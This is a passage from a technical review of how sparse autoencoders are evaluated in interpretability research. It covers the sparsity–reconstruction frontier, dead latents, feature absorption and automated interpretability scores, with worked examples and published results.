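The frontier could still help someone choose between designs if it ranked them correctly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on SynthSAEBench with five designs and L0 values from 15 to 45. One was the Matching Pursuit SAE, which chooses its active latents one at a time, while most other SAEs choose them all in a single step. It finds the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and does the same with what remains, for k steps in total.

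Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance of the five designs but did poorly on MCC and F1, which measure whether latents match the true features in direction and in firing, respectively. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, although they did less well at low L0, where many of their latents were dead. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.97, so the activations contained enough information to do better.

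Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then increased superposition by reducing the activations from 1,536 dimensions to 256 while keeping the number of features fixed. As the features became more crowded, explained variance fell for the other designs, as expected for a harder problem. It rose for Matching Pursuit, while its MCC and F1 fell. They attribute this to choosing latents one by one, which lets the SAE exploit accidental overlaps between directions. Each new latent can reduce the remaining error whether or not its feature is present, and crowding creates more overlaps.

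Correlations between features had a similar but milder effect. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened these correlations, explained variance rose for every design except Matryoshka, while F1 fell slightly, which is what hedging would produce.

The Matryoshka result is less secure. Korznikov and colleagues also ran four designs on SynthSAEBench, using their own training settings. They measured recovery as the cosine between each true feature and its closest latent, averaged over all features. With an L0 of 20, they found:

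| Design | Explained variance | Average cosine with closest latent |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Here explained variance ranks the designs in the right order, and Matryoshka comes last on both measures. Several differences could explain the disagreement. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a training term designed to revive dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs, which considerably improved the SAEs' results at low L0. Under MCC, each latent can also match only one feature, whereas under the cosine in the table, several features can share a latent. Matryoshka SAEs may also depend on a hierarchy among features, which their nested training is meant to capture. When Korznikov and colleagues generated independent features, Matryoshka SAEs recovered no more of them than BatchTopK or JumpReLU. But SynthSAEBench contains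 a hierarchy, so the lack of one can't explain why Matryoshka SAEs came last in the table.

On language models, the evidence favours Matryoshka SAEs, but it comes from other proxies. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on the eight SAEBench metrics. On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs were best on five of the eight, including tests of whether single latents match known concepts and whether editing a latent changes one concept without disturbing others. They were worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on the sparsity–reconstruction frontier.

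This pattern has limits too. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the rest. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, they lost their advantage on a test of removing unwanted correlations from a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for the reversal comes mostly from one language model.

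### The case for keeping the frontier

Karvonen and colleagues call the frontier "necessary but not sufficient", and their results give this view some support. The ReLU SAE had the worst reconstruction, and other designs also beat it on five of the eight metrics, so using the frontier only to rule out the weakest design would have been reasonable. Explained variance is also good at detecting whether training achieved anything. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones in 30 tests, and the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30. Two other common scores differed significantly in only 20 and 21 of the tests.

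Good reconstruction also supports a claim about behaviour. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, run a language model on SAE reconstructions in place of its own activations at one layer, using only latents that appeared in a calibration sample. They then prove an upper limit on the original model's expected prediction loss:

loss of original model ≤ loss of restricted SAE version + average change in loss from reconstruction + Δ × η

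Here η is the chance that new text requires a latent outside the calibration sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses. The full result also accounts for sampling error. If the SAE reconstructs activations well, the change in loss is usually small and the limit is tighter.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained limits better than uniform random guessing for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Random guessing is easy to beat, and measuring the original model's loss directly gives a tighter limit. They use the SAE to show that its reconstructions keep enough information to predict text. They state that this is a separate question from whether its latents are interpretable. In the dog example, the tilted latent preserves more of the activation than the pure one, so it would probably do better by this standard.

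The dog example also shows a problem with treating a good score on the frontier as necessary. The pure latent explains 60 per cent of the variance and the tilted one 85 per cent, so a researcher who required at least 70 per cent would reject the correct latent and keep the distorted one. Poor reconstruction shows that an SAE has left something out, but its latents may still be accurate. An SAE with low explained variance is unsuitable for a researcher who wants to account for everything in a layer's activations, but it may be the better choice for one who only needs a reliable "dog" latent.

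## Dead latents and absorbed latents

A dead latent never, or almost never, fires on a large sample of text. If 6,000 of an SAE's 8,192 latents are dead, it has only 2,192 working latents, and small SAEs tend to hedge by mixing correlated features. Researchers therefore report the share of dead latents and try to reduce it. Absorption is harder to notice. An absorbed latent fires often and looks right, but it doesn't fire on particular cases because a more specific latent has taken over its direction. Absorption also improves an SAE's tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction.

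### Why latents die

Training changes a latent's weights according to how they affect the reconstruction. A latent that doesn't fire has no effect, so training doesn't change its weights and it stays inactive unless something else changes. A latent can be inactive because the encoder gives it a negative value on every token, which the ReLU turns into zero. In a TopK SAE, it can also be inactive because its value is positive but never among the k largest.

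*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traced much of the problem to the average activation. In some models, a few of the numbers in an activation are large and nearly constant. Suppose one number is always about 1,000 and the rest vary around zero by about 1. A new latent starts with random encoder weights. If its weight on the constant number is 0.01, that number adds 10 to the latent's value, and the latent fires whatever the other numbers are. If the weight is −0.01, the number subtracts 10 and the latent never fires.

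Simon and colleagues measure how severe this is with a ratio, γ, which compares the length of the mean activation μ with the length of the vector of standard deviations σ:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

share of latents dead before training (ReLU) ≈ Φ(−C / γ)

share of latents dead before training (TopK) ≈ Φ(t − C / γ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. C depends only on the number of samples checked and is 4.26 for 100,000 samples. t depends on the fraction of latents a TopK SAE keeps and is 2.42 when it keeps 64 out of 8,192. With γ = 5, the formulas predict that 20 per cent of latents are dead in a ReLU SAE and 94 per cent in a TopK SAE. With γ = 15, the figures are 39 and 98 per cent. The TopK figures are higher because the SAE keeps the same few latents, those best aligned with the mean, on every input.

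The formulas assume normally distributed activations, but γ still tracked the initial death rate in real layers. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for ReLU deaths and 0.89 for TopK deaths. γ also explains why identical SAEs had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72 per cent dead latents on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures.

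Latents can also die during training. A high learning rate can push them so far that they never fire again, and a heavy sparsity penalty can switch them off. In an SAE trained on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, raising the L1 weight to 0.1 killed about 80 per cent of the latents, although the mean had not left any dead at the start.

### Counting dead latents

Different papers use different samples to decide which latents are dead. Simon and colleagues treat a latent as dead during training once it has not activated for 256,000 examples, and check 100,000 held-out examples for their final figures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso check 1 million samples. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, counts a latent as dead only if it never activates on the training corpus or the training queries.

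The number of tokens sampled affects how many rare latents are counted as dead. A latent that fires once per million tokens on average has a 90 per cent chance of staying silent for 100,000 tokens, a 37 per cent chance for 1 million and a chance close to zero for 10 million. An SAE with 1,000 such latents would therefore have about 900 counted as dead on the smallest sample, 370 on the next and none on the largest.

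Simon and colleagues found that their counts levelled off at about 100,000 examples, so few of their latents can have been this rare. On synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many of the supposedly dead latents in their sparsest SAEs did fire occasionally. Percentages of dead latents from two papers are comparable only if the papers used similar sample sizes.

### Reviving dead latents

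Resampling gives a dead latent new weights. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) uses a simple version. For each dead latent, the procedure picks a random activation and computes the residual, the part of the activation the SAE failed to reconstruct. It scales the residual to length 1 and makes it the latent's new decoder direction. It then sets the latent's encoder weights to the same direction at a tenth of the length and resets the latent's offset to zero.

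A second method, AuxK, comes from *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* by Gao and colleagues (2024). It adds a loss term that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the residual left by the live ones, which gives them a training signal they would otherwise lack. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) uses a variant that trains each dead latent on the example in the current batch that comes closest to activating it. The target is the whole example instead of the residual, so the latent may learn a mixture of everything in the example.

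AuxK was still in common use in 2026 and can work very well. *Explanations that Transfer* reports that it cut dead latents from 29 per cent to 0.4 per cent in an SAE trained on text embeddings from Google's Gemini. The SAE had 9,216 latents, with 64 active at a time. AuxK is slower when few latents can fire. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that sparser SAEs needed much more data to clear their dead latents, and that some never cleared them all.

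AuxK also applies the ReLU before computing the dead latents' reconstruction, so a latent whose value is negative on every input gets no signal from it. On one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75 per cent of latents were dead without AuxK and about 25 per cent with it. Simon and colleagues reduced the dead share to almost zero by centring, which means subtracting a typical activation before encoding. They set the SAE's initial offset to the geometric median, which a few extreme tokens barely affect.

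Dead latents now look like a manageable problem in small language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried, though the models were small and the SAEs had only 8,192 latents. The worst cases were in biology and vision. Centring fixed nearly all of them, but it still left about 58 per cent of latents dead after training on the genomic model Evo1. In Evo1, 4 of 4,096 directions carry 99 per cent of the variance, so only latents aligned with those directions can be among the top k.

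### What a low count shows

Reviving latents can improve the features an SAE finds. Simon and colleagues tested centring on synthetic data with a very large mean. The average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. On ESM3, they counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that identified them with an F1 above 0.7. An ordinary SAE with 8,192 latents captured 73 concepts, a centred SAE of the same size captured 127, and a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100.

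These experiments compare whole SAEs, so they can't show that the revived latents found the extra concepts. Centring also frees latents that would otherwise have helped reconstruct the mean, which may have found them instead. A more direct test would follow individual latents from death to revival and compare each with its closest true feature.

In other cases, SAEs with fewer dead latents did not have better features. On the same layer of ESM3, Simon and colleagues rescaled each activation to a standard size, a common preparation step. Dead latents fell from about 75 per cent to about 20 per cent, but the SAE captured fewer biological concepts. JumpReLU SAEs with centring reached zero dead latents on Evo1 and AlphaFold3, but had more than 640 latents active at once when the target was 64. The Matching Pursuit SAEs in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments never had any dead latents, but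 did poorly on MCC and F1.

A dead-latent count of zero is easy to reach because a latent only has to fire once to count as alive. Suppose a ReLU SAE has 5,000 dead latents on a sample of 100,000 tokens. For each one, a researcher could find the token where its pre-activation is closest to zero and raise its encoder bias until it barely fires there. If each latent then fires on one token, the dead count falls to zero, while L0 rises by only 0.05 and the reconstruction hardly changes. Deleting the dead latents would be even easier and would not change the SAE's outputs on the sample.

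An untrained SAE can also have almost no dead latents. Centring cut the share of dead latents on ESM3 from 83 per cent to almost zero before training, when every latent still pointed in a random direction. Resampling also lowers the dead count, since a reset latent will usually fire on the activation that supplied its new direction. That direction may mix several features that the SAE had missed, and only further training can separate them.

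Live latents can also be unreliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents in GPT-2 SAEs stayed active when the text was paraphrased. They looked separately at rare latents, which fired on 0.5 to 5 per cent of activations. When the SAEs kept 32 latents per token, a rare latent that fired on the original text also fired on the paraphrase 65 per cent of the time. With 128 latents per token, the figure was 50 per cent, even though reconstruction had improved.

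Some of those latents may track a particular wording, in which case they should stop firing when the wording changes. But many of the losses came from latents that had only just made it into the top k, so a small change could push them out. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps such latents above their closest competitors. The term raised the figure for rare latents by about 9 percentage points but left the share of live latents almost unchanged, so a count of dead latents would not have shown the improvement.

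A high dead count is more informative than a low one. If 70 per cent of latents are dead, the SAE has much less capacity than its size suggests. A count of zero means only that each latent has fired at least once, and we can infer very little from that about what the latents represent.

### From splitting to absorption

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, a general latent often splits into more specific ones. For example, "mathematics" may become "algebra" and "geometry". This feature splitting is often harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Each is easy to understand, and together they cover the general concept.

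In absorption, the general latent still fires, but it misses some inputs that have the feature it represents. It may fire on nearly every word that starts with S but not on "short", because a "short" latent now supplies the "starts with S" direction as well as its own. Someone who reads only the examples where the general latent fires will not see these misses.

A small calculation shows why training favours this. Let p be the direction of a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and c the direction of a child, such as "short". Both have length 1, they are at right angles, and the child never fires without the parent. Now move a share δ of the parent direction into the child latent's decoder, and adjust the parent latent's encoder to compensate:

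parent latent: encoder p − δc, decoder p

child latent: encoder c, decoder c + δp

With δ = 0 there is no absorption, and with δ = 1 it is complete. Each latent's value is the product of its encoder and the activation, with negative values set to zero:

| | Parent alone | Parent and child |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | p | p + c |
| Parent latent's value | 1 | 1 − δ |
| Child latent's value | 0 | 1 |
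| Reconstruction | p | (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c |

The reconstruction is exact for every δ from 0 to 1, but the latents' total activity falls. If the parent appears alone on 15 per cent of tokens and with the child on another 5 per cent, the average L1 penalty (before multiplying by its weight) is

0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 − δ) = 0.25 − 0.05δ

The L1 norm falls steadily from 0.25 to 0.20 as absorption increases, so an L1 penalty gives training a gradient towards absorption throughout. L0 stays at 0.25 until absorption is complete, then drops to 0.20. Once absorption is complete, the parent latent fires on 15 per cent of tokens, although its feature is present on 20 per cent, so it misses a quarter of its cases. A frontier plot shows this as an improvement because L0 is lower and explained variance is unchanged.

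Weighting the penalty by decoder length makes absorption less attractive, because the child's decoder direction grows to length √(1 + δ²). The average penalty becomes

0.15 + 0.05 × (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

The weighted penalty still falls as δ rises from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to about 0.22. It adds up the lengths of the vectors that the SAE uses to reach p + c, and the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides combined. Weighting by length therefore reduces the reward for absorption but does not eliminate it.

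The damage shows up in different scores for the two latents, so neither MCC nor firing F1 alone would reveal all of it. The parent latent's decoder still points exactly along its feature (cosine 1), but the latent's firing F1 drops to 0.86. The child latent fires at exactly the right times, but its decoder now has a cosine of only 0.71 with the child feature.

Chanin and colleagues proved the unweighted version of this result, then checked that training produces the absorbed solution. They trained a four-latent SAE with an L1 penalty on data generated from four orthogonal features. When the features fired independently, the SAE learned all four. When one feature (the child) fired only alongside another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent but still learned the two unrelated features correctly.

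If the parent feature's strength varies, the child latent can no longer supply exactly the right amount, so the parent latent fires weakly to make up the difference. With the child present, the parent latent had a value of 0.22 when the parent feature's strength was 1, 0.12 at 0.9, and zero at 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. They also saw a milder form when the child sometimes fired without the parent.

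BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption can still help them by allowing another latent to be active. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with 12 features and an average of 2 active latents per input. At the firing rates they chose, an average of 2.14 features were present, slightly too many for each to have its own active latent. Full absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a BatchTopK SAE would absorb features if it had enough active latents for all of them.

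### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in a language model, researchers need a concept whose correct answers they know, so Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few worked examples followed by a new word, and the model had to name its first letter. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, for each letter on the activations at the new word. They then compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. The SAEs they used had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

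None of the SAEs had latents that identified first letters as well as the probes did. In very sparse SAEs, the latents were usually right when they fired but missed many cases. In SAEs with a high L0, they caught more cases but also fired on the wrong words. The best balance came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, although it varied by letter.

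One "starts with S" latent had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. This effect almost disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent, so the model was getting the first letter from that direction.

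Chanin and colleagues turned this test into an absorption rate:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the single best latent, and add another if it raises the F1 of a combined classifier by more than 0.03. This allows for ordinary splitting.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. For each word, estimate how much setting each active latent to zero would reduce the correct letter's lead over the average of the other letters. (The lead is in logits, the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities.)
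4. Count absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.
5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and TopK SAEs on Llama. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Width probably matters because a larger SAE has room for more word-specific latents, each of which can absorb part of a general feature. Jakub Dvořák's *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* reports that the rate fell as sparsity decreased, from 12.7 per cent at an L0 of 22 to 1.0 per cent at an L0 of 445, in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents at layer 12.

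The metric probably underestimates absorption. It misses partial absorption because it only counts cases where the main latents are completely inactive. It also requires one latent to dominate. If two latents each supplied half of the "starts with S" direction on "short", neither would dominate and the metric would count no absorption. A training method that spread absorbed features over several latents could therefore lower the score without making the parent latent any more reliable.

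The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has copied the first letter from the word to the position where the model gives its answer, so changing the word's own activation no longer has much effect.

### Why two absorption metrics can disagree

To cover later layers, Chanin and colleagues proposed replacing the ablation step with a projection. The activation extends a certain distance along the probe's direction, and the new version asks what share of that distance one latent supplies:

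share = (latent's value × decoder direction · probe direction) / (activation · probe direction)

If the share is above a chosen threshold, the latent counts as absorbing. This test is faster than ablation and works at any layer. SAEBench uses a metric of this kind. Such metrics can also measure partial absorption. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), for example, reports separate averages for the share absorbed and for full absorption.

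The projection version of the absorption metric measures how much a latent contributes to the activation along a probe's direction, and the ablation version measures how much the model's answer changes when the latent is set to zero. If an activation extends 10 units along the probe's direction and one latent supplies 6 of them, its share is 60 per cent, which would count as absorption with a threshold of 50 per cent. But setting that latent to zero could leave the answer unchanged, either because the model never uses the information the probe found or because it holds a second copy of the answer elsewhere. The ablation version would then record no effect.

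Dvořák found a similar disagreement on the task of identifying whether a word starts with a capital letter. On Gemma-2-2B, the projection metric detected a dominant absorbing latent for 12 per cent of the words tested, compared with 3 per cent for random directions. The ablation metric detected none in 727 words on that model, and none in 273 words on the larger Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B still identified capitalization correctly 91 per cent of the time, and the ablation metric did detect first-letter absorption at the same layer.

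The ablation metric also depends on how well the model does the task. When Dvořák varied the prompts so that first-letter accuracy rose from 53 to 97 per cent, the ablation rate rose from 1.1 to 3.0 per cent, while the projection rate stayed at about 60 per cent. (The projection rate is much higher partly because it covers only words where absorption is already suspected.) A low ablation rate can therefore mean either that the SAE has little absorption or that the model is bad at the task.

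Dvořák concludes that the projection metric over-reports absorption of capitalization, perhaps because the SAE spreads such a common feature over several latents. That is plausible, but the effect is small and was found for only one property and one family of SAEs. The ablation metric could also be missing cases where several latents contribute together. The dispute matters less to someone who wants to use a latent as a detector, for instance of deceptive behaviour, because both metrics start with cases that the main latents missed, and a detector built on those latents would fail there whatever the cause.

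### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to reduce absorption is to allow more active latents. In Dvořák's measurements, raising L0 from 22 to 445 cut the absorption rate to less than a tenth. But the first-letter latents were most accurate at an L0 between about 25 and 100, and above that they increasingly fired on the wrong words. Choosing an SAE by its absorption rate alone would therefore lead to an L0 well above the range where its first-letter latents work best.

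Another option is to tie the weights, so that each latent uses the same direction in its encoder and decoder. The absorbed solution needs them to differ, because the parent latent detects p − c but adds p. The closest tied solution has latents along (p − c)/√2 and (p + c)/√2. It also reconstructs both activations exactly, but it needs two latents for the parent alone and one for the parent and child together. With the same frequencies as before, its L0 is

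0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.35

This L0 is higher than the 0.25 that the true features would give, so the mistake no longer improves sparsity. If the parent instead appears alone on 5 per cent of tokens and with the child on 15 per cent, the mixed solution has the lower L0, at 0.25 compared with 0.35 for the true features. Tying therefore protects a parent such as "starts with S", which has many different children, better than a parent that usually appears with the same child.

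Tying also fails when the SAE keeps only the latents with the largest values. For example, a tied TopK SAE that can use only one latent for this pair might have two latents pointing along p and (p + c)/√2. When the parent appears alone, their values are 1 and 0.71, so the SAE keeps the first. When both features appear, the values are 1 and 1.41, so it keeps the second. Both reconstructions are exact, but the parent latent is again inactive whenever the child is present. Matching Pursuit SAEs have the same weakness because they select latents in a similar way and have no separate encoder.

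Tying the encoder to the decoder causes errors when features are in superposition. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.3, a tied latent for one of them has a value of 0.3 whenever the other fires alone. A separate encoder can avoid this by using a direction orthogonal to the neighbouring feature. A tied SAE either keeps the false value or needs a higher threshold, which makes it miss weak occurrences of the right feature.

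Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own. Suppose the parent latent is in this first set and the child latent is not. When both features fire, the first set can reconstruct p, leaving a squared error of 1. If the parent latent has been absorbed, the first set reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. If the child feature is present on 5 per cent of tokens, absorption adds 0.05 to the first set's average error, and training will normally avoid that unless the gain in sparsity outweighs it. This protection disappears if the parent and child latents are in the same set.

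However, the first set is a small SAE, so minimizing its error encourages hedging. In this example, its error is lowest when the parent latent tilts about 17 degrees towards the child. The loss on the full set of latents counteracts this, so the actual tilt should be smaller, but Matryoshka training still replaces some absorption with hedging.

Another drawback, besides weaker reconstruction, is dead latents at low L0. Standard AuxK doesn't fix this well because it trains every dead latent on the small residual that the full SAE leaves, even though the first set leaves a much larger one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a separate residual for each set, which reduced the number of dead latents but didn't eliminate them.

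Whether the benefits outweigh these costs is less certain than the theory suggests. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest firing F1 on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, as one would expect if their parent latents have fewer gaps, but F1 also reflects hedging and other errors, so it does not isolate absorption. The test may also have been unusually favourable to them. Their sets contained the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the first three sizes match the numbers of features in the top three levels of the synthetic hierarchy. Researchers could not match the sets to a language model's hierarchy in this way, because they don't know its levels. The close match is probably not the whole explanation, though, since Matryoshka SAEs also came first when the hierarchy had six levels below the root and only two children per parent.

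## Automated interpretability scores

A researcher can compute an SAE's sparsity, reconstruction and dead-latent count without knowing what any latent means. An automated interpretability (autointerp) score is meant to test meaning. One language model writes a description of a latent, and another uses it to predict when the latent fires. If the predictions are accurate, researchers usually conclude that the latent stands for something a person could understand.

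### From firing text to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the procedure that several later studies use. It has four steps:

1. Run a language model and its SAE over a large sample of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each latent fires.
2. For each latent, collect short passages that make it fire and mark the firing tokens. A second model, the explainer, writes a short description of what the passages have in common. Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages per latent, while other studies rely mostly on the passages where the latent fires most strongly.
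3. Give the description to a third model, the judge, with new passages, only some of which make the latent fire. The judge predicts which ones do.
4. Compare the predictions with what the latent actually did.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023) introduced the original scoring method, simulation. GPT-4 described neurons in GPT-2, then predicted from each description how strongly the neuron would fire on every token. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.

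Simulation is expensive, so Paulo and colleagues replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the judge predicts whether a latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens highlighted, and the judge predicts whether those are the tokens on which the latent fires. They compared the methods' costs with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, and checked the scores against people's ratings of 81 descriptions:

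| Method | Cost per 100,000 latents | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |

The methods can give very different scores to the same description of a latent. The explainer described a latent in Gemma 2 9B as responding to web links that contain query parameters. This description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The judge could easily distinguish a highlighted link from highlighted ordinary words, but it could not identify which parts of a link made the latent fire.

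Scores from different studies also have different baselines. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use a form of detection with 14 test passages per latent. Ten are random, two are among those where the latent fires most strongly, and two come from a sample weighted by firing strength. If the latent does not fire on the random passages, a judge that always predicts "no" scores 71 per cent (10 of 14). The same judge would score 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages.

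An autointerp score depends on the explainer's description and the judge as well as on the latent. For one latent in Paulo and colleagues' study, the explainer was given only the passages that activated the latent most strongly, and it described them as being about food and leftovers. That description scored 0.89 on detection. When given passages from the latent's whole activation range, the explainer wrote a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. For another latent, passages from the whole range led to the better description, which scored 0.93, compared with 0.74 when the explainer was given only the strongest passages.

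Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, scored latents without using descriptions of them. They showed a judge five passages, four that made a latent fire and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. People's accuracy averaged 65 per cent across 56 latents from a small model, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. This method removes the explainer as a source of error, but the result still depends on which non-firing passages the test includes.

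### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose a latent fires only on golden retrievers and the explainer describes it as "dogs". The test has 50 passages about golden retrievers, where the latent fires, and 50 random passages where it does not. If 2 per cent of the random passages mention another kind of dog, the judge wrongly predicts firing on one passage and gets the other 99 right, so the description scores 99 per cent.

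Now replace the random passages with hard negatives, which are non-firing passages that resemble the firing ones. If all 50 are about other breeds, the judge gets every one of them wrong:

| Description | Score with random negatives | Score with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "Dogs" | 99% | 50% |
| "Golden retrievers" | 100% | 100% |

If a latent fires only on golden retrievers, the incorrect description "dogs" scores almost as well as "golden retrievers" when the negatives are random passages. But "dogs" would be nearly useless for predicting when the latent fires in ordinary text. If 1 passage in 10,000 mentions golden retrievers and 200 mention other dogs, only about 1 in 200 predictions that the latent will fire would be correct.

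Paulo and colleagues recognise this problem. Most latents fire on less than 0.1 per cent of text, so a word that triggers a latent will rarely appear in the random passages, and the test can't show whether the latent responds to the word everywhere or only in a certain context. They suggest taking negatives from passages that activate latents with similar decoder directions. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) takes a simpler approach, using a small text-embedding model to find the non-firing passages most similar to the firing ones.

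A description can also be too narrow. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on about 0.01 per cent of tokens. A purely random test set would probably contain neither, so it could not test any description of the latent.

Adding firing passages, as SAEBench does, only partly solves this. Suppose the latent fires equally often on both subjects, but with an average strength of 10 on Socrates and 2 on Los Angeles. The strongest passages will all be about Socrates, so the explainer may well write "mentions of Socrates". In the 14-passage test, the two strongest passages will also be about Socrates, and each of the two weighted passages has a one-in-six chance of being about Los Angeles. Using a description that misses half of the latent's firings, the judge would still be right on about 13.7 of the 14 passages,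 or 98 per cent.

Sampling test passages evenly across the range of firing strengths would help with this latent, but hard negatives would not, because the missing cases are passages where it fires. Paulo and colleagues took ten test passages from each tenth of the range and found that descriptions based only on the strongest-firing passages did much worse on the weakest-firing ones.

### Latents that miss their own concept

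An accurate description can score highly even if the latent fails to fire on many examples of the concept described. Suppose a latent fires on only half of all mentions of watermelons. Every firing passage in the test is about watermelons. Random passages almost never are, so the test rarely includes the mentions that the latent misses, and the description "watermelons" scores close to 100 per cent. An absorbed latent, such as one for "starts with S" that does not fire on "short", can get a high score for the same reason.

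Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) designed a test for how often a latent fails to fire on text similar to the passages that activate it, described in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that made a latent fire and asked it to write 10 similar ones, without any description of the latent. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires.

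They tried this on an SAE from Gemma Scope with about 1 million latents. Of the 1,347 latents they tested with an autointerp score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were at fault, human raters compared the originals with 62 new passages that had failed to activate a latent. The raters judged 79 per cent of these indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of passages that did activate the latent.

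The 82 latents are only 6 per cent of the high scorers, so most interpretable latents passed. But the sample was probably favourable, because Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely in 2 million tokens or that often stopped firing when the passage was shortened. These rules removed about four-fifths of this SAE's latents, and rare latents may be the least reliable.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports a similar result for short phrases. When an adjective was added to a noun, some of the noun's latents stopped firing. Their autointerp scores were close to those of the latents that kept firing, so the scores did little to predict which latents would stop.

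Sensitivity and autointerp can also rank SAEs differently. Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more latents had higher autointerp scores. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with 1 million. A researcher who picked the SAE with the best autointerp score would therefore tend to get latents that miss more cases. The fall is modest, but it also appeared across smaller SAEs of seven designs, including Matryoshka.

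The average autointerp score can also hide faults in the most important latents. Researchers usually score a random sample of latents and weight them equally, although some latents contribute much more than others. Zhang and Wang found that the ten most frequently firing latents typically supplied 7.8 per cent of an SAE's total activity on an input. In an SAE with 16,000 latents, a random sample of 200 has about a 12 per cent chance of including any of those ten. Across hundreds of SAEs, the latents that supplied the largest shares of activity were less interpretable than the rest, so an unweighted average makes an SAE look easier to understand than it is in use.

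### SAEs with frozen random parts

If autointerp scores show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, an SAE prevented from learning should score much lower. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, after finding that most SAE designs recovered few of the known features in synthetic data. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents alongside three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent's decoder direction is random and never changes, but the encoder trains normally.
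- **Frozen encoder:** each latent's encoder direction is random and never changes, but its threshold and decoder train normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction starts at random and may move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder trains normally.

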